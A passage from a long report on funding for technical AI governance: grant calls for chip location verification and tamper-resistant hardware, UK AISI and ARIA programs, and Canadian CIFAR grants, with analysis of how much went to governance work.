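The enclosure ends up with $200,000, the processor with $100,000 and the survey with nothing. If the funder found another $100,000, Ben would decide where it went, and he would choose the survey over more work on the processor.

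A committee that averaged the two scores would have given each project one block. The survey has the highest average, at 7, and the first blocks for the enclosure and the processor average 6.5 each. The S-process instead favours projects that excite at least one recommender, even if the others are doubtful. This suits an early field in which experts disagree about what will work, but a grant does not show that the recommenders agreed. Recommenders could publicly object to a grant, though none did in the FlexHEG round.

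### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Longview accepted applications to its HEM call until 6 June 2025. It preferred devices that could be in use within one to five years, through a software update or an addition to existing chips, and it required devices to work with leading Nvidia GPUs. It was also open to funding FlexHEGs, but most of the call concerned simpler devices. One of Longview's main interests was location verification.

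A chip could report its position using GPS, but its owner could feed it false signals. Longview considered timing the chip's replies more promising. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Because the number is different each time, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

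A signal in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the server receives the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal had 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Longview wanted a margin of error of roughly 100–500 km, which corresponds to round trips of 1–5 milliseconds.

The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Suppose a smuggler has a chip in Shanghai and wants it to appear to be in Singapore, about 3,800 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 25 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Shanghai and back. A relay computer in Singapore would not help, because it would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the chip's signature.

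A strict distance limit has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster, whatever equipment a smuggler has. Signals in glass fibre are slower, but microwaves travel through air at almost the vacuum speed. A smuggler with a direct microwave link could therefore keep a chip 700 km away and still answer in about 4.7 milliseconds. A calculation based on fibre would wrongly place that chip within 470 km. Using the vacuum speed avoids this error but gives a larger circle, so a reply after 5 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 750 km.

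Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip can look farther away than it is even if no one has tampered with it. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. Large circles are still of little use near a border, since a circle with a 500 km radius around Hanoi, for example, includes the Chinese city of Nanning.

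The timing method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. If the owner extracts the key, another machine in the permitted country can reply in the chip's place. An early prototype had a related weakness, because it trusted the server's central processor, which the owner might control. Longview suggested having the Nvidia chip sign the reply itself, or encrypting the connection between the chip and the landmark server. It also wanted researchers to test how well the system resists key theft and deliberate delays. By May 2026, engineers had demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

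### The other devices Longview wanted

Offline licensing would let a regulator act when a location check shows that a chip is in the wrong place. The chip would need a digitally signed licence to run at full speed, and the licence would expire after a set number of operations. Without a new licence, the chip would slow down or switch off important functions. A regulator could refuse to renew the licences of smuggled chips. However, anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences freely, so Longview asked researchers how to protect the key.

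Longview also wanted limits on how fast data could leave the machines that store a model's weights. The weight files are much larger than a model's ordinary answers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 500 gigabytes of weights in about seven minutes. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take almost six days, but the machine could still send several hundred pages of text every second. Simple software limits are easy to write, but an insider who controls the system could remove them. Longview therefore proposed competitions in which one team builds a limiter and another tries to defeat it.

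Longview wanted to use sensors outside a chip to estimate how much work it is doing, or to tell whether it is training a model or running a finished one. The sensors would measure power consumption or electromagnetic signals, which attackers have long used to work out a device's secrets. Data centre operators could add such sensors without redesigning the chip. Because a sensor might also reveal more than a regulator needs to know, applicants had to explain how they would protect the other information.

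The people holding these devices might want to break them. Longview asked for enclosures that engineers could fit to existing Nvidia hardware, and did not specify whether an enclosure should surround one chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. A larger enclosure protects more connections but is harder to open for repairs. Longview was interested both in enclosures that erase a chip's keys during a break-in and in ones that leave lasting evidence for an inspector to find.

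Longview was willing to pay specialist teams to attack both the new devices and the security features already in AI chips. It was especially interested in secure boot, which checks a chip's software at startup, because many HEMs would depend on it. New software cannot fix some flaws in a chip's physical design, so engineers need to find them before the next generation goes into production.

The most ambitious item was a focused research organisation, a temporary institution with its own engineers working full-time on one technical goal. Longview considered giving it an initial $2–10 million to produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. A grant near the top of that range would have used all the money Longview expected to award. Longview also offered to fund workshops for hardware engineers, cryptographers, AI researchers and officials, who rarely meet.

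Longview has closed the call, but its page lists no recipients or award amounts, so a total of grants cannot yet include a figure for it.

### Foresight's security grants

The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals: Security Technologies for AI-Relevant Systems* lists total funding of $4.5–5.5 million a year and typical grants of $10,000 to just over $300,000. Its subjects include protected computing environments, records that nobody can secretly alter, and hardware that can prove what software it is running. It also covers cryptography for AI auditing and governance. One such method, multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

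Foresight's program belongs in the overlapping class because it also pays for general cybersecurity. None of the four past projects that Foresight describes involved building chip hardware. Two fit the survey's definition of technical AI governance. One tested how well language models could carry out cyberattacks, and the other built a database of AI security incidents. Foresight gives no amounts for these grants, so the total cannot yet include them.

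Foresight has since announced that it is changing the program's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. Government funding for verification has grown in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Scaling Trust program.

### Could states, chipmakers or regulators abuse these devices?

Critics doubt that any enclosure would stop a government that owns the chips, because it can hire skilled engineers and spend months working on them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that an enclosure only has to make an attack too expensive to repeat on the tens of thousands of chips that a leading model needs. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, and removing its controls costs another $10,000 and destroys the chip half the time. A state that wanted 20,000 unrestricted chips would have to attack 40,000 and spend $1.6 billion, while 20,000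 ordinary chips would cost $600 million.

That reply works for attacks that someone has to carry out on each chip, but not if one stolen key or software flaw unlocks all of them, so adversarial testing is very important.

Longview Philanthropy was less optimistic about states. It thought that a state willing to break the rules openly could probably defeat an HEM, and that ordinary companies would mostly follow the rules without one. It saw the greatest benefit in deterring a "covert" adversary, which would cheat only if it expected to escape detection. Inspections, cameras and the threat of diplomatic consequences could add to the deterrent. Deterring covert cheating is a more realistic aim than stopping every attack, and it would still help a treaty, because a government that wants to stay in has reason to avoid being caught.

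Hidden backdoors are a harder problem. A country may refuse to use a chip if it suspects that the manufacturer left a secret way in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted FlexHEG designs to be open so that outsiders could audit them, but a published design with no backdoor does not prove that the factory followed it. Longview acknowledged that backdoors could be a serious barrier to trust, but it did not prioritize direct work on detecting them and offered to fund only surveys and position papers on the subject.

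HEMs could also become tools of surveillance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund answered that the chip would check the rules locally and send no data out without its owner's permission. The chip would mostly receive information, in the form of new rules. The devices would go into data centres, not personal computers, and requiring several parties to sign each rule would make it harder for one government to impose its own. The fund also said that FlexHEGs would remove the need for chip registries and location tracking.

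Location verification offers limited privacy. Longview's answer was that a check should reveal the country a chip is in but not its exact position. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that timing checks would not enable government surveillance, but it campaigns for a location-verification law, and its sister charity received a small grant from the FlexHEG round. Longview's answer is reasonable for a timing check alone, which usually places a chip within a circle too large to identify a building, but it would not hold for a system that also collected detailed reports from the machines.

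### What the grants produced

There is little public evidence of what the FlexHEG grants produced. The fund told applicants to set clear conditions for success, such as a video of a working prototype or a detailed design, but its public list describes nearly all the grants only as general support. This includes the $1.2 million for Amodo Design, so the list does not show which component the firm was to build.

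In a recruitment notice on the online forum LessWrong, jonathan h described TamperSec's product as enclosures meant to block even nanometre-scale changes to an AI chip, and so to stop thieves from taking model weights and owners from disabling governance features. The company was hiring two engineers and someone to develop the business, which shows that it was growing and looking for customers. The notice describes what the product is meant to do, but is not evidence that the enclosure survives an expert attack.

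The wider design was still incomplete in June 2025, about six months after the fund expected to make its awards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report for ARIA, described several ways to build the system. One would reuse the component that connects a chip to its network, which could be easier than redesigning the chip. The report listed the enclosure and the compliance processor, by then called a "guarantee processor", as future projects.

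Chipmakers' own security features had not solved the problem by April 2026 either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the protected computing areas in Nvidia's H100 needed more research before regulators could rely on them to check AI training. Existing versions did not support work shared between several GPUs, and leading training runs use hundreds or thousands.

Software alone is not yet a practical substitute for hardware-based verification. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, writes in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that cryptographic proofs are still far too expensive for AI. It also argues that attackers have many cheap ways to defeat security that does not extend down to the hardware.

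Other researchers want to monitor the cables between chips rather than modify the chips themselves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that copy a data centre's network traffic and send it to a protected environment for auditing. Two rival countries could then check each other's work without trusting the same chips, which would avoid much of the backdoor problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops a related method that records evidence of what a cluster has done. This method cannot detect undeclared chips, so inspectors would need another way to find them.

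Network monitoring may therefore be ready sooner, though a FlexHEG, unlike monitoring, could stop a forbidden computation before it runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential analysis. Most of this would be new construction and would cost far more than a prototype grant would provide.

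### How lawmakers and Nvidia took up location checks

Location verification has influenced policy more than FlexHEGs have. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress on 15 May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips before export. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to put the requirement in place, according to the legislative news site Legis1. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion to restricted buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0.

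By July 2026 supporters expected to attach the bill to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Senators were still considering this in mid-November. The draft would accept location signals, data centre inspections or company statements, so even if it passed, it might not require the kind of timing system Longview wanted to develop.

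The industry's public and private views seem to have differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

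In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. At first the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that its records support audits by the Commerce Department. The November announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China.

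The tool estimates a chip's location from communication delays and from technical reports that the servers send, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia provides the tool for free and says it will help combat smuggling. The company did not say when the new requirement would begin. The announcement covers only one group of customers, so a smuggler who buys through another kind of company may never have to install the tool.

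The two philanthropic calls probably contributed little directly to the bill or to Nvidia's tool. Longview was still accepting applications when lawmakers introduced the bill, and the lawmakers said the necessary technology already existed. The FlexHEG round had funded a design meant to make location tracking unnecessary. Prototypes and workshops may have helped make the idea familiar in Washington, but neither the bill nor Nvidia's tool is known to use anything the grants produced.

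CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the most careful assessment of how useful location checks would be. It found timing checks affordable, though not cheap, and better suited to large numbers of chips than physical inspections alone. They would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The centre thought policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It recommended letting companies try different methods before the government chose one. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also recommended having an independent, government-certified organisation run the servers, whereas Fleet Intelligence comes from the company that sells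 the chips.

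## What has the UK government funded?

The UK government has funded technical AI governance research mainly through two bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and has run three grant programs since 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious research that may well fail, runs two larger programs on making AI systems trustworthy. All five programs belong in the overlapping class.

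### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The government announced these grants at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and might receive more money. The first phase, worth £4 million, opened on 15 October 2024. UK-based organisations had six weeks to apply and could do so with foreign partners. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the rest of the £8.5 million would become available "in due course" through further phases.

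The scheme excluded work on models, and the guidance for applicants illustrated this with the example of misinformation. Applicants could not propose training a model to make fewer factual errors, but they could propose ways for people to trust genuine digital content even when AI output is unreliable. This rule excluded much AI safety research but left plenty of room for governance research. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* suggested work on identifiers for AI agents, logs of what agents do, "circuit-breaking" algorithms, and ways to report incidents to people who can act on them. It also suggested studying how insurers could price rare but enormous losses.

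The Institute was most interested in AI that might exist within two to five years, and less in highly advanced abilities that could take much longer. It did not require applicants to connect their work to a global catastrophe, whereas Open Philanthropy's governance call did.

More than 300 universities, businesses and non-profits applied. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82 proposals. A panel of experts, chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity firm NCC Group, then judged these on merit and likely impact. The Institute chose the final 20 projects, about one application in 15.

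### How many of the 20 projects fit the definition?

The UK AI Security Institute published each project's title and leaders, and short descriptions of the main themes. Based on this information, four projects clearly count as technical AI governance, seven are borderline and nine do not count. The table lists the clear and borderline projects.

| Project leader | Subject | Capacity | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
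| Adel Bibi, Oxford | Testing and certifying agents that operate a computer | Assessment | Clear |
| Yali Du, King's College London | Evaluating how groups of AI agents cooperate | Assessment | Clear |
| Shoaib Ehsan, Southampton | Privacy risks from models that work out where a photograph was taken | Assessment | Clear |
| Marios Kogias, Imperial College London | Confidential and certified use of models (C3Infer) | Verification and security | Clear |
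| Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Edinburgh | Behaviour of AI agents in games | Assessment | Borderline |
| Syed Zaidi, Leeds | Cooperation among AI agents in telecom networks | Assessment | Borderline |
| Mark McGill, Glasgow | Social risks of AI in wearable devices | Assessment | Borderline |
| Qian Lu, Coventry | Risks of developing driverless vehicles with AI-generated data | Assessment | Borderline |
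| Haris Shuaib, Newtons Tree | Oversight of language models in clinics | Assessment | Borderline |
| Carl Macrae, Nottingham | Investigating AI safety incidents | Ecosystem monitoring | Borderline |
| Martin Thomson, Health and Safety Executive | Safe AI in high-hazard workplaces | Operationalization | Borderline |

Miceli-Barone's project is borderline because the team wants to improve agents' behaviour as well as understand it, and Reuel and colleagues exclude work that simply makes AI better behaved. The Health and Safety Executive's project is also borderline, since it may be more about industrial practice than new technical methods. However, the Executive is Britain's workplace safety regulator, so its findings could shape what inspectors look for.

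The nine projects outside the definition include AI risk training for union members, a study of disinformation and public disorder, an AI guide to investment strategies and the Oxford project on hard choices. Some are not technical, and others would build a useful AI tool but not a new way to set, check or enforce a rule.

Grants were capped at £200,000, so the four projects that were clearly technical AI governance received at most £800,000 in total. Including all the borderline projects raises the maximum to £2.2 million. If every grant was close to the cap, technical AI governance received between a fifth and just over half of the first phase's funding.

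Three of the four clear cases were about assessment. No project was clearly about access, operationalization or ecosystem monitoring. None of the 20 titles mentions agent identifiers, activity logs or circuit breakers, although the guidance had suggested all three. Perhaps few people proposed such work, or the reviewers preferred other applications.

### Did a second phase follow?

No second phase appears to have opened. The UK AI Security Institute's later funding page, *Grants*, describes the program's objectives in the past tense and says that applications have closed. That leaves about £4.5 million of the announced £8.5 million with no known awards. The Institute's next program opened in March 2025 with a similar budget of £5 million and included societal resilience among its subjects, so it may have replaced the second phase, though the government has not said so.

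The 20 projects were due to report within 12 months. The clearest published result is the Imperial team's shared memory for protected parts of a processor. Bibi's team at Oxford was still working towards certification. The Institute does not appear to have published results for the program as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether any project has changed a regulator's practice.

At least one of these subjects has since become more important to the government. In October 2026 it said it would look at how to identify and report AI "near misses", which are incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. It also wanted lessons from them to spread quickly (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Macrae's project was about building processes for this kind of learning.

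### The Challenge Fund

The Institute opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total as £5 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the budget could support at least 25 projects.

Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards prevent people from misusing a model, for example by making it refuse to help with a cyberattack. Redwood Research is known for its work on control. Alignment research tries to make AI do what people intend, and societal resilience covers the same topics as the systemic grants.

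Technical AI governance could fit under any of these headings. Building a stronger safeguard is safety research, but developing a reliable way to measure how much effort it takes to break one is technical governance, because it would help a regulator judge a developer's precautions. A project's title may not show which kind of work a team is doing.

The fund was open to universities and non-profits in any country, while the systemic grants had been for UK-based organisations, including businesses. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. They first sent an expression of interest, which the Institute aimed to answer in two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a "research sponsor" on the Institute's staff to improve their full proposal, usually for about two weeks, and a decision was due within four weeks after that.

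The Institute paid recipients monthly in arrears, after they had reported on agreed milestones. A university can usually cover the costs in the meantime, but a small non-profit would find it harder, since a one-year project costing £200,000 means spending nearly £17,000 a month before the money arrives. The Institute would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. Neither that notice nor the Institute's grants page lists any recipients, so the £5 million is a planned budget, and the share that went to technical AI governance is unknown.

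### How the Institute divides its grants between alignment and governance

The Institute's largest grant program, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the Institute announced the first 60 grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms both figures.

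The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, which is five times the maximum in the Institute's other two programs.

The £27 million is more than 12 times what technical AI governance could have received, at most, from the systemic grants. That comparison exaggerates the Institute's own preference for alignment, because much of the money came from partners who joined specifically to support it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, several philanthropic funders and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes also took part. The Institute also does much of its governance work itself, by testing models, and its grant figures do not include the cost of that work.

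A few alignment grants may count as governance too. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to AI systems. They are also studying "memory design". Designers can make an AI system forget things, which lets them shape its behaviour in ways that would not work with people. Although the project is only a small part of the program, it arguably fits the survey's definition because one of its aims is to give policymakers tools for governing AI.

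Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the Institute on 30 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter reportedly warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The warning is a reason to worry about alignment, and also a reason to do governance research, because outsiders have more need to check developers' claims if developers cannot be sure that their techniques work.

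In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said applications for another funding round would open that summer. The Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust

Scaling Trust has a budget of nearly £50 million and funds ways for AI agents to deal with each other securely on people's behalf. For example, when a hospital's agent is buying supplies from a manufacturer's agent, the hospital needs to know that the other agent really represents the manufacturer, and it does not want to reveal the highest price it would pay. A digital signature can show who authorised the manufacturer's agent, and a protected area of a processor can keep the hospital's price limit secret while the two agents negotiate.

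One track of the program pays for tools, which are open source by default so that anyone can inspect them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams on this track. Martin Kleppmann of the University of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation lead one of them, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure. Tariq Elahi at Edinburgh leads work on the security of the protocols that agents use to communicate. A team at the RDI Foundation is working on assessment, building a benchmark of how well agents can audit and verify cryptographic protocols.

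Some of the tools are for machines in the physical world. Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge is putting watermarks into robots' movements. If this works, an observer could check which control policy a robot is following by watching it move, without access to its software. A team at the company Matta is providing data from autonomous manufacturing for others to use, which is less directly related to governance.

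The theory track began with two teams. One is studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself, and the other is studying "self-proving" models, which learn to give a proof with each answer. For example, a model's answer might be that 8,051 is not a prime number, with 83 and 97 as proof. Anyone can multiply the two numbers to check the answer without trusting the model or knowing how it works. Most questions that matter to a regulator have no such simple proof, and a correct answer would not show that the developer had followed a rule in training the model.

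ARIA also runs the Arena, a competition that tests agents and tools with open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks. The results should be better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, because the other competitors have a reason to find weaknesses.

The survey's definition covers much of this work. If agents start making contracts and payments, investigators will need to identify them and trace what they did. Scaling Trust mostly helps agents and their users check each other. It is less useful for the treaty verification that Longview and the FlexHEG funders had in mind, which requires inspectors to know what a rival country is doing with its chips. Protected processors and cryptographic proofs could serve both purposes.

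The £50 million is the program's budget, and ARIA is still awarding grants every quarter through a rolling call. Only some of the teams would count as doing technical AI governance research, but if a tenth of the money went to that work, it would be £5 million, more than the Institute awarded to all 20 systemic projects.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's other program, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million. It aims to use large numbers of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, both software and physical machinery. In its method, a "world model" describes mathematically how a system such as a power grid behaves, and a specification defines what must not happen, such as a voltage going above a limit. A "proof certificate" then shows that a proposed controller meets the specification, in a form that a computer can check quickly.

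Most of the early grants on ARIA's *Funded projects* page for this program went to mathematicians and computer scientists developing languages for such models and proofs. Several of these projects have finished, and the program now has a rolling call for work on cybersecurity. The program mainly aims to make systems safer, so most of the £59 million does not count as technical AI governance. Work on certificates for regulators would count, because an official could use them to confirm a safety claim without repeating the developer's analysis.

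### Support for third-party assurance

AI assurance means checking AI systems and giving others grounds to rely on them. For example, an assurance firm might test a medical model for a hospital that wants to buy it. In 2025 the government published a plan for the assurance industry that included an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new assurance technologies.

This fund comes closer to being dedicated to technical AI governance than any AISI or ARIA program, because new methods for testing and verifying AI are technical AI governance almost by definition. It also has a commercial purpose, since the government wants a large British assurance industry. The industry already supports about 12,500 jobs, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The products that sell best may not be the ones regulators most need, because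 a company has more reason to buy a test that reassures its customers than a tool that could expose its own false claims. The fund's £11 million, like the Challenge Fund's £5 million, is a budget and not a total of awards.

The government has promised more support for verification. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office called verification an important part of reducing serious risks from AI, and said it would give details of its support for British work "in the coming months".

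### The October 2026 spending plan

The Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the Institute on 24 October 2026, before that month's Budget. This is 30 times the amount of the first phase of the systemic grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for the Institute's testing and research and for developing technical standards. It does not mention grants to outside researchers.

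Other parts of the plan offer money to outsiders, but for different purposes. A £25 million challenge fund will support British AI and cybersecurity innovators as part of a program to improve the country's cyber defences. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists £60 million for research and procurement and £15 million for an AI challenge prize, but it doesn't link either to governance and lists no separate item for verification.

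At a parliamentary committee on 30 November, Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Another is that developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Both would need technical work on access, verification and incident reporting. He also said the Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

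*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) puts the new Budget money at £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It is for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Institute's £120 million is probably part of the £500 million, so adding the two figures could count it twice. The statement mentions no outside research grants.

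The government's recent announcements therefore increase demand for technical AI governance but direct the new research money mainly to its own staff. The Institute could still award some of it as grants to outside researchers. A tenth of the £120 million would be £12 million, three times the funding for the first phase of the systemic program.

Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri argue that the Institute should not become a research funder, because this would overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. The Challenge Fund gives some support to this view, since every shortlisted applicant needed a research sponsor's time. They would prefer the Institute to develop a research agenda with ARIA on a subject such as verification or tracing agents' actions, and to help set the priorities. ARIA already has grantmaking staff and a large budget, so this is a sensible division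 of work, provided that ARIA will fund tools that regulators need as well as more speculative research.

### Does the Institute depend too much on developers' goodwill?

The Institute is best known for testing new models before their release, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the Institute can no longer take pre-release access for granted.

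They also acknowledge how much the Institute has achieved without legal powers. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and other countries' safety institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. It has also attracted skilled technical staff even though private companies pay more.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the Institute by comparing it with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833, which began with four inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He argued that expertise has to exist before a law can work, and added that the government would legislate wherever necessary.

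The comparison also supports the critics. Like the factory inspectors, the Institute has expertise, but it has no equivalent of their legal right to enter the mills. When the government launched the systemic grants in October 2024, it also promised legislation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In his November 2026 statement, Burnham was still asking those companies to be transparent and offering them the Institute's help with testing.

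Tools like the Imperial team's could make access easier to negotiate, because a company would find it harder to refuse a test by citing trade secrets. They would not help if the company, or its own government, refused access outright.

Developers also contribute to programs connected with the government that tests their models. Besides supporting the Alignment Project, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a combined total of up to £200 million in AI credits and other help for the new AI Biosecurity Lab. These contributions give the government more to lose if relations with the companies break down, but they don't show that the Institute has softened a test result. The Alignment Project's grants also go to outside researchers.

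## What have other governments funded?

Canada and the United States both pay outside researchers for work that includes technical AI governance. Canada's C$27 million research program runs until 2029. The American money comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, and from AI Forge, a program that two research agencies launched in June 2026. All of these programs belong in the overlapping class. The European Union's AI Office has instead bought technical help through tenders.

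### Canada's research program

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with two streams of research, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The government directs one stream. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit research organisation, runs the other, in which researchers propose their own projects.

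CIFAR's money comes from a single agreement, listed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* at C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029. It funds research on "critical questions related to AI safety". The expected results include trained researchers and knowledge that Canadian policymakers can use, but the agreement does not name any kind of technical governance work.

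The Canadian program's directors said they would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Open Philanthropy's governance call had nearly the opposite priority. The program also excluded research on environmental impact, some of which would count as technical AI governance under the survey's definition.

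By March 2026 CIFAR had announced four sets of grants:

| Announced | Type of grant | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Grants | 10 | C$100,000 each |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 each |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 each for one year |
| March 2026 | Catalyst Projects, second round | 8 | Over C$1 million in total |

The first Catalyst Grants lasted a year and could each support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The second round was for research that draws on the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The amounts for the two larger networks come from Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*.

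The four Alignment Project grants are Canada's part of the British-led program. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each team also gets computing resources and expert support, and may get a second year of funding. The grants total C$660,000 for one year or C$1.32 million for two, neither of which matches the "$1M" in the headline. The British figure of £27 million may already include the Canadian money.

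Together the 24 projects received about C$4.1 million, counting one year of the Alignment Project grants. That is 15% of the agreement's C$27 million, although almost a third of its term had passed. CIFAR may be keeping money for later rounds, and some of the total presumably pays for training and for running the program.

### How much of the Canadian money went to governance?

Under the survey's definition, four of the 24 projects clearly count as technical AI governance, eight are borderline and twelve do not count.

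One clear case is Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta on measuring failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure.

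Statisticians have ways to reduce that number. In a simplified example, one unusual type of request makes up one in 10,000 conversations and causes all the failures. The tester runs 1,000 requests of that type and sees ten failures, a rate of one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure per million conversations, from only 1,000 trials. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tester knows which requests are dangerous and how common they are. Jiang wants to apply standard tools for rare events to language models, because without such estimates nobody can compare models or set a safety standard for them.

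Gauthier Gidel at Mila is developing a cheaper, automated way to find a language model's vulnerabilities, borrowing from methods for fooling image-recognition systems. Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma and Randy Goebel are creating benchmarks and tests for AI in robots, driverless cars and programming tools. Both projects are assessment work, though developers could also use the results to improve their models.

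The fourth clear case is a project on certification led by Jesse Perla at the University of British Columbia. Davidson writes that current rules focus on technical malfunctions and offer no way to certify AI for a specific professional role. Perla's team plans to evaluate whether a system makes economically rational choices and to model how several systems interact. The team hopes to produce a blueprint for certification standards in fields such as health care and finance.

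The largest borderline grant is the C$700,000 for a network on protecting courts from synthetic AI content. A reliable method for detecting fabricated evidence would count as technical AI governance, but new rules of evidence would not, and the network's title could cover both. The other borderline cases include:

- Sheila McIlraith's project at the University of Toronto on turning documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents
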